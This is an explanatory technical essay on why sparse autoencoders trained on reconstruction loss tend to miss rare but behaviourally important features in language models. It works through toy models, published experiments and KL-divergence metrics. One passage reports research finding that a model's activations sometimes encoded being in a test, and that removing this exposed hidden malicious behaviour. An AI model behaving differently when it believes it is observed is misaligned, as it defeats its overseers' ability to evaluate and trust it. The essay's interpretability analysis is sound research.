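# Reconstruction loss versus downstream importance in what neural network dictionaries learn

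## What is a dictionary trained on a network's activations?

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer passes a list of numbers, called an activation, to the next. Text enters a language model as tokens (words or pieces of words), and every token has its own activation at every layer. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers often use for experiments, has 768 numbers per token in its residual stream, the running vector that each layer takes in and adds to.

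Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internals. Single neurons work badly as the unit of explanation, though they are the obvious place to start. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

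A dictionary is a long list of directions, learned by training a second, much simpler network to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few of them. Researchers hope that each direction stands for one thing. The usual training goal is to make the sum close to the original activation, regardless of what the larger network does with that activation afterwards. Training may therefore fill a dictionary with parts of the activation that hardly affect behaviour, and may leave out a part that is rarely active but matters a great deal when it is. Bricken and colleagues note that their training did not use downstream effects, which left those effects available as a later check.

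### Features and superposition

A feature is a direction or pattern in the activations that the network itself uses. For example, a model might have a direction for French text, so that its activations on French words extend far along it. When several features are present, the activation is the sum of their directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present. This picture is a well-supported working hypothesis, and "feature" is hard to define. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) loosely defines a feature as a property of the input that a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron to, and acknowledges that this definition is slightly circular.

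A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 directions at right angles to one another, and a language model presumably needs far more features than that. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them slightly overlapping directions. This works because most features are absent from most tokens, so overlapping features are rarely present together. Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were present nearly all the time, the network stored only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs whose members pointed in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

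*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through a simple case in which a network stores two features in a single number. Each feature is independently on (1) with probability $p$ and otherwise off (0), and the network stores only the difference $h = f_1 - f_2$. If $h$ is 1, only the first feature is on, and if $h$ is −1, only the second is. If both are on, they cancel and $h$ is 0, the same as when both are off. With $p$ at 1%, both are on for only one token in 10,000, and reading the positive and negative parts of $h$ separately recovers about 99% of the variance of each feature. A purely linear readout recovers at most 50%, however rare the features are. Recovering more requires a nonlinear step, which the autoencoder has.

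### The sparse autoencoder

The standard dictionary is a sparse autoencoder, or SAE: a wide one-layer network that takes in an activation and rebuilds it from a few active parts. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write the baseline form as

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

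Here $x$ is the activation, with $d$ numbers. The first line is the encoder. It subtracts an offset, multiplies by a matrix, adds another offset, and then applies the ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. The result $z$ has $n$ entries, usually many more than $d$, and most of them are zero. Each entry is a latent. The second line is the decoder: it multiplies each latent by that latent's own direction, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and adds up the results to give the rebuilt activation $\hat{x}$. Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to make this loss small:

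$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction loss, the squared error between the activation and its reconstruction, which researchers usually report as a mean (MSE). The second is a sparsity penalty, the sum of the latent values times a constant $\lambda$. Without this penalty, the autoencoder could use hundreds of latents on every token, and they would be no easier to interpret than the original activation.

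In another small example from Shi and colleagues, three features have directions in a plane, each of length one and at 120 degrees to the others. An autoencoder has three latents, and its encoder and decoder both use those directions, with no offsets. If only the first feature is present, at strength 2, the encoder computes 2, −1 and −1, the ReLU sets the two negative numbers to zero, and the decoder returns the original activation exactly. The autoencoder can therefore reconstruct three features in two dimensions without error, as long as only one is present at a time. If all three are present equally, their directions cancel and the activation is zero, so no method could distinguish that input from an empty one.

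The sparsity penalty makes this reconstruction slightly imperfect. With one active latent of value $z$, the loss is $(2 - z)^2 + \lambda z$, which is smallest at $z = 2 - \lambda/2$, so the latent is always below the value of 2 needed for exact reconstruction. Gao and colleagues avoid this shrinkage with a different activation function, TopK, which keeps the $k$ largest latents and sets the rest to zero. This removes the need for a penalty, so the loss is just the squared error. In their tests, TopK autoencoders reconstructed activations better than ReLU autoencoders with the same number of active latents per token.

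A latent may match a feature, cover part of one, blend several, or match nothing that the network uses, though many papers call latents "features" anyway. The dictionary's width is the number of latents, $n$, which the researcher chooses. For a layer of 512 neurons, Bricken and colleagues tried widths from 512 to 131,072, and Gao and colleagues used up to 16 million latents on activations from GPT-4. L0 is the average number of latents active per token. For example, in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) trained ordinary SAEs of width 46,080 on GPT-2 small, and the one they examined most closely had an L0 of 69.4.

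A dead latent is one that has stopped firing. Dead latents are a practical problem in wide dictionaries. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of latents die when they took no countermeasures, and cut this to 7% in their 16-million-latent autoencoder, partly by training the dead latents to reconstruct what the live ones had missed. Whether a latent counts as dead depends on how long it must go without firing, which was 10 million tokens for Gao and colleagues and 500,000 for Braun and colleagues. A latent that fires once in a million tokens would probably count as dead under the shorter threshold but not the longer one, and it might be working properly.

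Researchers disagree about how useful these dictionaries are. In two large evaluations, SAEs did worse than simple baselines, such as logistic regression or plain prompting, at detecting or steering concepts that researchers had named beforehand. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, accept those results but argue that the strength of SAEs is finding concepts that nobody had thought to name. If they are right, omissions are a serious problem, because a researcher who does not know what to look for cannot easily notice that a concept is missing from the dictionary.

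### Testing a dictionary inside the model

Low squared error alone does not show that a dictionary is good. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide dictionary with one active latent per token could rebuild every activation perfectly by having a latent for each possible activation, but it would explain nothing.

Researchers also test the dictionary inside the model. They run the model on some text up to the chosen layer, replace the activation with the SAE's reconstruction, and run the remaining layers with their weights unchanged. Then they compare the model's next-token predictions with and without the replacement.

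KL divergence is one way to make the comparison. It measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Suppose the next token can only be "yes" or "no". The original model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and "no" 0.1. With the dictionary in place, the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4. The KL divergence is $0.9 \ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 \ln(0.1/0.4)$, or $0.365 - 0.139$, about 0.23 nats. It is zero when the predictions are identical and positive otherwise. The order of the distributions matters, since swapping them gives 0.31 nats.

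Cross-entropy loss increase uses the actual text instead. A language model's cross-entropy loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. If that token was "yes", inserting the dictionary raises the loss from 0.11 to 0.51. If it was "no", the loss falls from 2.30 to 0.92, because the model with the dictionary is less confident in the wrong answer. Cross-entropy can thus improve on some tokens by chance, whereas KL divergence is positive whenever the model's probabilities differ from the original ones. The two measures agree on average when the text follows the original model's probabilities. If "yes" comes next 90% of the time, the average increase in cross-entropy is also 0.23.

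Scores for a dictionary can make the damage it does to a model look smaller than it is. Braun and colleagues found that an ordinary SAE with an L0 of 69.4 raised GPT-2 small's loss on their test text by 0.145, from 3.139. By one common score, the largest autoencoder that Gao and colleagues trained recovered 98.2% of the performance lost when the activation is set to zero, but it left GPT-4 predicting text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the compute. Setting the activation to zero damages a model so badly that almost any dictionary scores well by comparison.

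### Variance, downstream importance and stakes

People who say that a dictionary should capture the "important" features can mean quite different things.

One way a feature can be important is by accounting for much of the variance in the activations. Minimizing squared error directly favors such features, because leaving out a direction along which activations vary widely adds a lot of error. A feature can account for a lot of variance by being large, common, or both.

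A feature's downstream importance is how much the model's output changes when the feature is removed on an input where it is active. A natural measure of this is the KL divergence between the outputs with and without the feature.

A component of the activations can matter a lot for reconstruction but little for the model's output, or the reverse. Braun and colleagues found the direction of greatest variance in GPT-2 small's activations just before layer 10. At every position after the first token, they replaced each activation's component in that direction with the component from unrelated text. The output barely changed, with a KL divergence of 0.01, the lowest among the top 30 directions. Their ordinary SAE nevertheless reconstructed the component faithfully, and it had a cluster of 593 latents pointing partly away from that direction. The direction is almost exactly that of the huge outlier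 activations at the first token, which the test left unchanged, so part of its variance comes from a position where it may well matter. At the other positions, though, the SAE was reconstructing a component that the model hardly used.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a small share of the variance had a large effect on a model's output. The paper computed a direction for each word in a model's vocabulary from the average effect that a small change in the activation has on the model's likelihood of producing that word, immediately or later. It then split vectors that stand for particular concepts into a part built from a few of these word directions and a remainder. According to Shi and colleagues, who review the results, the word-direction part held a median of only 6 to 7% of the variance of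 a concept's vector. Swapping that part for the corresponding part of another concept put the new concept among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, while swapping the remainder did so in 5%. The method picks directions for their effect on output words, so a strong effect is partly expected, and the small share of variance is the more informative result. The models are proprietary and Shi and colleagues found no independent replication, so the percentages are best treated as one team's measurement on one task.

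No loss function by itself measures the stakes, meaning how much the resulting behaviour matters to people. In the two-word example above, the divergence is 0.23 nats whether the two words are "however" and "moreover" or "approve" and "reject" on a bank transfer. Some of the ordinary SAE latents that Braun and colleagues catalogued raise the probability of words that open a new paragraph, such as "Finally" and "Furthermore". Removing one might noticeably shift the model's predictions without harming anyone. By contrast, Gurnee and colleagues report that a model's activations sometimes represented that it was in a test, and that removing the component representing this could bring out otherwise hidden malicious behaviour. Such a component may be inactive on nearly all ordinary text.

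An SAE trained on squared error is rewarded for explaining variance in the network's activations. Other methods train on something closer to the output. The most direct is end-to-end training, which scores a dictionary by the KL divergence it causes in the model's predictions. But both kinds of loss are averages over a large body of text, so a feature that is almost never active contributes almost nothing to either. What does each training objective reward, and what happens to rare mechanisms?

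## Why does a reconstruction loss favour features that fire often?

We can easily calculate how much a dictionary gains from representing a rare feature with a single latent. The calculation also shows that the sparsity penalty is not the reason rare features are at a disadvantage.

### What one latent saves

Take a feature whose direction has length one. It fires on a share $p$ of tokens, always with size $m$, and no other feature overlaps with it. Without a latent for this feature, the dictionary misses it entirely, and the squared error is $m^2$ on every token where it fires. With a latent that points in the right direction and takes the value $f$, the loss on such a token is

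$$(m - f)^2 + \lambda f$$

As in the earlier example of shrinkage, the best value is $f = m - \lambda/2$. Substituting it gives a loss of $\lambda m - \lambda^2/4$, which is $(m - \lambda/2)^2$ less than the original $m^2$. The feature is active on a share $p$ of tokens, so the average saving per token is

$$p\,(m - \lambda/2)^2$$

For example, if $m$ is 2 and $\lambda$ is 0.4, the best latent value is 1.8. The loss on an active token falls from 4 to 0.76, a reduction of 3.24. If the feature fires on one token in a thousand, the average reduction is 0.00324 per token.

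The frequency $p$ multiplies the whole expression. A latent adds to the penalty and reduces the error only when it fires, so if a feature is a thousand times rarer, both effects are a thousand times smaller. Whether the latent lowers the total loss therefore depends only on whether $m$ exceeds $\lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.4$, representing a feature smaller than 0.2 doesn't lower the loss, however common the feature is, but representing a feature of size 2 does, even if it fires once in a billion tokens.

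The reduction in loss is also proportional to $p$ under other sparsity methods. With a fixed penalty $\lambda$ for each active latent, the reduction is $p(m^2 - \lambda)$. In a TopK autoencoder, if a feature of size $m$ replaces a smaller one of size $s$, the reduction is $p(m^2 - s^2)$.

With unlimited latents and training, a dictionary would include every large enough feature, however rare. Real dictionaries miss some of them because features compete for a limited number of latents. The training data also contain few examples of a rare feature, and a latent that seldom fires gets little gradient, the signal used to adjust it, and may stop firing altogether.

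### Three invented features

Three invented features show the scale of the problem. To keep the numbers simple, they ignore $\lambda$, so each saving is just $pm^2$.

| Feature | Firing frequency $p$ | Size $m$ | Squared error saved per token | Expected firings in 500 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $10^{-2}$ | 1 | $10^{-2}$ | 5,000,000 |
| B | $10^{-4}$ | 1 | $10^{-4}$ | 50,000 |
| C | $10^{-8}$ | 3 | $9 \times 10^{-8}$ | 5 |

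Feature C saves about 1,100 times less than B and 110,000 times less than A. Compared with B, its larger size multiplies its saving by nine, but its rarity divides that saving by 10,000. C would need a size of 100 to save as much as B.

Suppose C marks a rare phrase in the prompt, and the model behaves quite differently after reading it. The saving of $9 \times 10^{-8}$ would be the same if C marked an unusual spelling of a place name. Under a KL loss, the saving would depend on how much C changes the model's output, though it would still be multiplied by $p$.

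### Competition for latents

A dictionary with only two latents would represent A and B. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, extend this reasoning to any number of latents. They assume that each latent serves a single feature and that different features lie at right angles to one another, and they acknowledge that real features violate both assumptions. The average loss is then

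$$\sum_i p_i\, L_i(n_i)$$

where $p_i$ is how often feature $i$ fires, $n_i$ is the number of latents devoted to it, and $L_i(n_i)$ is the loss that remains on a token where it fires. Training amounts to dividing $N$ latents among the features so as to make this sum small.

Suppose every feature has size 1 when present. One latent then reconstructs a feature exactly, with a sparsity penalty of $\lambda$, and a second latent adds nothing. A latent for feature $i$ therefore reduces the expected loss by $p_i(1 - \lambda)$, so $N$ latents reduce it most when each represents a different one of the $N$ most frequent features. If features differ in size $m$, the same argument ranks them by $pm^2$ when $\lambda$ is small. Feature C then ranks below any feature of size 1 that fires more than about once in 11 million tokens, and a language model may well have a great many of those.

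The best evidence that real dictionaries follow this order comes from Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity*, in which Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on activations from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. To check which concepts had a latent of their own, they gave the model a short text ending in the concept, such as a physicist's name, and took the five most active latents on the last token. A language model described what each latent responds to, and a person judged whether any description singled out the concept.

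*Scaling Monosemanticity* checked which chemical elements, cities, animals and foods had a latent, using 100 to 200 concepts of each kind, and counted how often each name occurred in text similar to the SAEs' training data. Common elements almost always had a latent, and rare ones did not. In all three dictionaries, a concept had a 50% chance of having a latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. When the paper plots the results against frequency multiplied by the number of live latents, the three curves nearly coincide.

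By this rule, a dictionary would need about a billion live latents to learn a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. Of the invented features, B would need about 10,000 live latents and C about 100 million, though the rule leaves out size, which would help C a little. The total number of latents would have to be higher, because about 65% of the latents in the largest dictionary were dead, leaving roughly 12 million live. If the same share died in a larger dictionary, a billion live latents would require almost three billion in total.

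Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough and name tens of streets in many of them, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs in their largest SAE. The dictionary can sometimes represent a concept that has no latent of its own. For example, a latent for large cities that are not capitals and another for New York State would together identify New York City. Such combinations lower the incentive to learn a dedicated latent, because the other latents leave less reconstruction error for it to remove.

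Templeton and colleagues could not tell how far a missing latent reflects rarity in the SAE's training text and how far it reflects rarity in the model's, because the two texts were very similar and a concept rare in one was rare in the other. The count of names is also approximate, since a search for "lead" finds the verb as well as the metal. But the same relation between frequency and dictionary size appeared in all four categories, so counting errors are unlikely to have produced it.

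### When extra latents go to common features

Making a dictionary wider may not bring in rare features as steadily as this suggests, because an SAE can use many latents to represent a single feature with more than one dimension. Michaud and colleagues call these features manifolds. For example, a model might represent the days of the week as points around a circle. When they trained small SAEs on points from a circle, each latent covered a wide arc in an SAE with 4 latents and a narrower one in SAEs with 8 or 24. The total loss fell slightly as latents were added, since dividing the circle more finely let the SAE use sparser activations.

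Slightly improving the reconstruction of a common feature can reduce the loss more than learning a rare one. Giving A a second latent that removed one part in 100,000 of its original squared error would reduce the loss by $10^{-7}$ per token, more than the $9 \times 10^{-8}$ from representing C perfectly.

Michaud and colleagues work out when this becomes a serious problem. Suppose the frequency of the $i$-th most common feature falls as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and the loss remaining on a manifold with $n$ latents falls as $n^{-\beta}$. If $\beta$ is greater than $\alpha$, the number of features found grows in proportion to the total number of latents, $N$. If $\beta$ is smaller, latents accumulate on common manifolds and the number of features found grows only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$. In a simulation where only the most common feature was a manifold and $\alpha$ was 0.5, a dictionary with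 100 million latents found 3 million features.

It is unclear whether this happens in practice. Michaud and colleagues found that an SAE could use at least 10,000 latents on a hollow sphere of high enough dimension, where every point is the same distance from the centre. But real features vary in strength, and when the researchers let the distance vary, adding latents stopped helping after about two per dimension. They consider this the strongest argument against the problem. They also looked at Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, and did not find the large numbers of latents pointing in nearly the same direction that one would expect if many latents were sharing one simple manifold.

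The value of $\alpha$ is harder to establish. They suggest 0.5 to 0.7, based on the firing frequencies of Gemma Scope latents. But the slopes they measured were −0.57 and −0.74, and under their formula the slope should equal $-(1+\alpha)$, which would make $\alpha$ negative. They leave the question open, and this evidence doesn't settle it.

### Few examples and small gradients

Even a dictionary with a spare latent for C has to learn C from examples. Templeton and colleagues point out that if an SAE needs a fixed number of examples to learn a feature, the training data must grow in proportion to the number of features. If it needed 1,000 examples, a feature that fires once in a billion tokens would take a trillion tokens to learn. The larger Gemma Scope dictionaries were trained on 8 billion tokens, in which C would fire about 80 times.

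A dictionary also learns rare features more slowly. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, analyse a latent that fires on the right tokens but whose direction is still partly wrong. The gradient moves the direction towards the correct one only on tokens where the feature is active, by an amount proportional to the remaining error. Averaging over tokens therefore multiplies the gradient by the firing frequency, so B's direction needs 100 times as many steps as A's for the same fractional improvement.

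In their model, latents are either on or off. If a latent can take other values, the multiplier is $pf^2$, where $f$ is its value when active. This equals the saving when $\lambda$ is zero, so C learns about 110,000 times more slowly than A.

Vafaii and colleagues prove that if the frequency of the $i$-th feature in a dictionary of $K$ features falls as $i^{-\alpha}$, the slowest part of the dictionary takes at least $K^\alpha$ times as long to learn as the fastest. With 16,384 features and $\alpha$ equal to 1, that is a factor of 16,384. Many SAEs are trained with Adam, an optimizer that adjusts the step for each parameter according to the size of its recent gradients. Adam narrows the gap, but Vafaii and colleagues show that under simplified conditions it is still at least $K^{\alpha/2}$, which is 128 in the same example.

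To correct this, they rescale each update by how active the latents are, which cancels the factor of frequency. Under the assumptions of their theorem, the dictionary then learns rare and common features at the same rate. They built this rule into a new kind of dictionary, BeFOND, and tested it on the benchmark from *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026). The benchmark generates artificial activations with 768 dimensions from 16,384 known features, so researchers can check directly which ones a dictionary has found. With one latent for every feature, BeFOND detected the rarest quarter of the features better than all the other dictionaries. BeFOND also computes its latents differently, refining them over several steps, so the learning rule may not be the only reason for its advantage.

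The rarest features in this test were still fairly common, with a base firing probability of $5 \times 10^{-4}$, five times that of B and 50,000 times that of C. Rescaling cannot help with a feature that never occurs in the training data, and C is more likely than not to be absent from the 50 million tokens on which Vafaii and colleagues trained their Gemma dictionaries. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) try a separate approach, supplying more examples by fine-tuning an SAE on text from a particular subject.

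A latent for C would also be hard to keep. In a ReLU autoencoder, a latent gets no gradient from tokens on which it is inactive, so it can learn a feature only if it already fires when that feature is present. Even a latent that had learned C perfectly would fire on average once in 100 million tokens, so it would have about a 90% chance of staying inactive throughout a given 10-million-token stretch. Templeton and colleagues would then have classified it as dead. Reviving dead latents by training them on the remaining error, as Gao and colleagues did, could gradually make this one stop representing C, because on ordinary text most of that error comes from other features.

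### Tests with known features

The clearest tests use artificial data, because nobody has a complete list of the features in a real language model. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 known features. Each SAE had 3,200 latents, enough for every feature to have its own, and a target of 20 active latents per input, which matched the average number of active features. Competition for latents alone therefore cannot explain a failure to learn a feature.

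The researchers drew the firing frequencies from a range of about one input in 16 to one in 316,000. Four kinds of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, while TopK recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent.

This is unsurprising given how the data were built. The rarest 57% of the features account for only about 1.4% of all firings, and their sizes follow the same distribution as those of the other features, so they also account for only about 1.4% of the variance. A dictionary that missed all of them could still get an excellent reconstruction score. Even the rarest of these features fires about 300 times as often as C.

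Rarity explains only part of these failures. Korznikov and colleagues repeated the experiment with all 3,200 features firing equally often, each on one input in 160. TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three methods explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features, and BatchTopK found only 3. Those three methods failed here for reasons unrelated to frequency, so their low scores in the first experiment are weak evidence about its effect. TopK's fall from 99.9% here to 43% in the first experiment is much better evidence, because the same method succeeded when no feature was rare.

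Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend testing SAEs with only 4,096 latents on their 16,384 features, arguing that dictionaries for language models are always smaller than the unknown number of true features. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) follows this recommendation and builds the frequency bias into its test. It assumes that such SAEs learn roughly the 4,096 most frequent features, and treats the other 12,288 as outside the dictionary.

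Better reconstruction doesn't guarantee better features either. Matching Pursuit SAEs select their latents one at a time, subtracting each one's contribution before selecting the next. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that these SAEs lower reconstruction error by exploiting overlaps between features, without learning the true features. In the same benchmark, Matryoshka SAEs, which must also reconstruct the activation from smaller subsets of their latents, reconstructed poorly but matched the true features best.

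### The importance weight that a dictionary lacks

If C is so rare, why would the network represent it at all? The network learns its features under a different loss, in which a rare feature can still be important. The toy models of Elhage and colleagues make this explicit. The network compresses a list of features $x$ into $h = Wx$ and rebuilds it as $\hat{x} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$. Its training loss is

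$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - \hat{x}_i)^2$$

Here $I_i$ is the importance of feature $i$, which the researcher sets by hand to represent how much a real network's loss depends on that feature.

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes a run of this model with 32 features, 8 dimensions and importance weights that decline as $0.9^i$. The network learned to represent the 22 most important features well and dropped the other 10. Every feature was absent 95% of the time, so only their importance determined which ones the network kept.

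In a real language model, nobody sets $I_i$. The model keeps a feature if doing so improves its own training objective, such as next-token prediction, by more than some other use of the same space. Frequency still matters, because a feature that is never active cannot improve a prediction, but a network has room for a great many rare features. *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) studies a similar toy model in which all features are equally important. If the features do not overlap, a network with $d$ dimensions can reduce its loss by an amount of order $pd$. With overlapping features and a cubic activation function, the reduction can be of order $pd^3$ when $p$ is small enough. Apart from constant factors, 10 dimensions with overlap can then reduce the loss as much as 1,000 dimensions without it. A dictionary with far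 fewer latents than the network has features must leave some out.

A network may also have learned a feature from different data than the dictionary is trained on. A behaviour that came up often during fine-tuning might hardly ever appear in the general text later used to train the dictionary. Learning the feature would then barely reduce the dictionary's loss, even though it helped the network during fine-tuning.

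When researchers train an SAE on the activations $h$, its loss does not include the importance weight $I_i$. The toy model suggests that the network also doesn't store important features at a larger size, which would have made the squared error favour them. When feature $i$ is the only one present, the network multiplies its value by the squared length of its direction, then adds the offset. That squared length must be close to 1 for the network to rebuild the feature accurately, whatever its importance. Among the 22 features that the network kept, the most important had about nine times the weight of the least important, but representing either one would reduce the loss of an SAE trained on $h$ by about the same amount.

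## How far apart are reconstruction error and effect on the model's output?

Reconstruction error and effect on the output might be more closely related in real language models than in these toy models. If activations varied most along the directions that later layers use most, a dictionary that explained the variance would also preserve the output.

### Little variance, large effect

Statisticians faced the same problem with principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a dataset varies most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for the most remaining variance, and so on. Analysts often keep the first few components and discard the rest, because no other choice of the same number of directions gives a smaller squared error.

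Suppose a dataset varies along two independent directions, with a variance of 100 along the first and 1 along the second, and the output equals the second coordinate. Keeping only the first coordinate explains 99% of the variance (100/101) but none of the output, while keeping only the second explains 1% of the variance and all of the output.

Most outputs depend on both directions. If the output is $w_1 a + w_2 b$, where $a$ and $b$ are the two coordinates, its variance is $100\,w_1^2 + w_2^2$. With equal weights, the first direction accounts for 99% of the output's variance too, so squared error is a good guide to the effect on the output. The second direction matters more only if its weight is over ten times as large. For a language model, then, how good a guide squared error is depends on how much more strongly the later layers respond to some directions than to others.

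Such cases occur in real data. *A Note on the Use of Principal Components in Regression* (Jolliffe, 1982) gives the example of predicting the height of the cloud base at an airport. The height depends on humidity, which is roughly the gap between the air temperature and the dewpoint, the temperature at which the air would be saturated. Temperature and dewpoint rise and fall together, so their sum varies a lot and their difference very little. In data from Cardiff Airport for 1966 to 1973, the last principal component was approximately this difference. It accounted for 0.4% of the variance and was easily the best predictor of cloud height.

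Jolliffe also cites published examples from chemical engineering, monsoon forecasting and economics, including a useful component that accounted for only 0.04% of the variance. He picked these cases to refute a rule of thumb, so they don't show how often the rule fails. In the two best-known earlier examples, only the components with large variance had mattered.

### Errors of the same size

Researchers can test whether the direction of a reconstruction error matters in language models by changing the direction while holding the size fixed. In 2024 Wes Gurnee did this with SAEs trained on GPT-2 small. For each activation, he picked a random point as far from the activation as the SAE's reconstruction was. He substituted the reconstruction and the random point for the activation in turn, and compared the model's next-token predictions with the original ones over 2 million tokens.

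The random point was chosen to have the same squared error as the reconstruction, but for SAEs on the residual stream, the average KL divergence was 2.2 to 4.5 times as high with the reconstruction, depending on the layer. For SAEs on the outputs of attention layers, the ratio was 0.9 to 1.7. Gurnee called the errors pathological. One possible explanation is that training on squared error systematically discards information the model uses.

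The random points may also have been too weak a baseline. A random direction in 768 dimensions has components along many directions in which activations hardly ever vary, and the model may barely use those directions. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, tried more realistic errors. They generated two artificial activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones and scaled the difference between them to the length they needed. In a second version they used the difference between two real activations. They excluded the activation under test, because moving from it towards another activation partly erases it, and they found that this erasure made the effect on the output larger.

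Lee and Heimersheim confirmed Gurnee's original result. With either of the new baselines, though, the KL divergence was generally much closer to that of the SAE's reconstruction, and at layer 6 it was nearly the same. The match varied considerably between layers, so Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, slightly overstate the follow-up work's findings when they say it made the effect disappear.

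In the two-direction example, if an error has length one and a random direction, on average half of its squared length lies along the second direction, which determines the output. If its direction instead comes from a normal distribution with the same covariance as the data, the average share is only 1/11. The second kind of error would therefore do less damage than the first in that example, but in GPT-2 it did more. So on average, the model is more sensitive to directions along which its activations vary than to directions along which they don't, and variance is some guide to importance.

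The size of the reconstruction error is an imperfect guide to its effect on the model's output, since errors of the same size had effects that differed several-fold. A dictionary's errors do about as much damage as a random but realistic change. If the dictionary had given priority to what the model uses, its errors should have done less damage.

Lee and Heimersheim also lengthened the errors to see how the effect grows with distance. The KL divergence typically stayed low at first and then rose roughly linearly. Squared error can mislead here too, because 100 errors of length 5 add up to the same squared error as one error of length 50. If the flat stretch extends past 5, the 100 small errors have almost no effect, while the large one may change the prediction completely.

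The flat stretch around an activation, where small changes have little effect, seems to be specific to activations the model itself produces. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) reports that artificial activations assembled from SAE latents behaved more like real activations when they matched the statistics and geometry of real latents, but still lacked this flat stretch. GPT-2's output apparently depends on something about an activation besides which latents are present and how strongly. Because the experiment used new combinations of latents rather than reconstructions of particular activations, it doesn't measure how much a typical reconstruction loses.

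A large squared error can also have little effect on the model's output. The high-variance direction before layer 10 of GPT-2 small is one example. Braun and colleagues found another when they compared dictionaries that raised the model's loss by almost the same amount. One trained on the output alone left much larger errors in the activations of every later layer than the ordinary SAE did.

### When the variance changes

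Researchers often report reconstruction as the share of variance explained, which can be higher in one model than in another even when the squared error is also higher. Suppose the variance of the activations is 100 in a small model and 400 in a larger one, and the squared error is 10 in the first and 20 in the second. The larger model has twice the error, but the share of variance explained is 95%, compared with 90% in the small model.

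*Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026), one researcher's log of experiments, compares SAEs on the middle layers of models of different sizes, with the number of active latents held fixed. In larger models, the SAEs explained a larger share of the variance but preserved the model's behaviour less well. The log attributes the rise in variance explained to the growing variance of the activations. It has not been peer reviewed, and its author presents the result as a warning about one common setting, not as a general law. Even if the result does not generalize, these percentages are not comparable across models, because each is measured relative to the variance of that model's activations.

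### Tracing an effect through the error

Inserting a reconstruction and measuring the damage gives a single total. To find out which behaviours depend on the missing part, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, keep the error in the calculation. They write each activation as

$$x = \hat{x} + \epsilon(x)$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the SAE's reconstruction and $\epsilon(x)$ is the reconstruction error. Since the two add up to the original activation, the model behaves exactly as before. Each latent and each error term is now a separate node, and researchers can change one while leaving the others alone.

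They then choose a number $m$ that measures the behaviour. For example, after "The teacher", $m$ could be the log probability of "are" minus the log probability of "is". The indirect effect of a node $a$ is the change in $m$ when the researchers replace the node's value with the one it takes on a contrasting prompt, such as "The teachers":

$$\mathrm{IE}(m; a) = m\big(x_{\text{clean}} \mid a = a_{\text{patch}}\big) - m(x_{\text{clean}})$$

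Computing this separately for every node would take far too long, so they estimate it from the gradient, the rate at which $m$ changes as the node changes:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}(m; a) = \nabla_a m \cdot (a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}})$$

This takes two runs of the model and one backward pass, however many nodes there are. The estimate was too low for some nodes in the earliest layers, so they used a slower version that combines gradients from ten points between the two values. When there was no contrasting prompt, they set the node to zero instead.

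In the two-direction example, a dictionary that keeps only the first direction reconstructs the activation (10, 1) as (10, 0), leaving an error of (0, 1). Because $m$ is the second coordinate, setting the latent to zero leaves $m$ unchanged, while setting the error to zero lowers it from 1 to 0. The error accounts for the activation's whole effect on $m$, though it has only about 1% of the activation's squared length.

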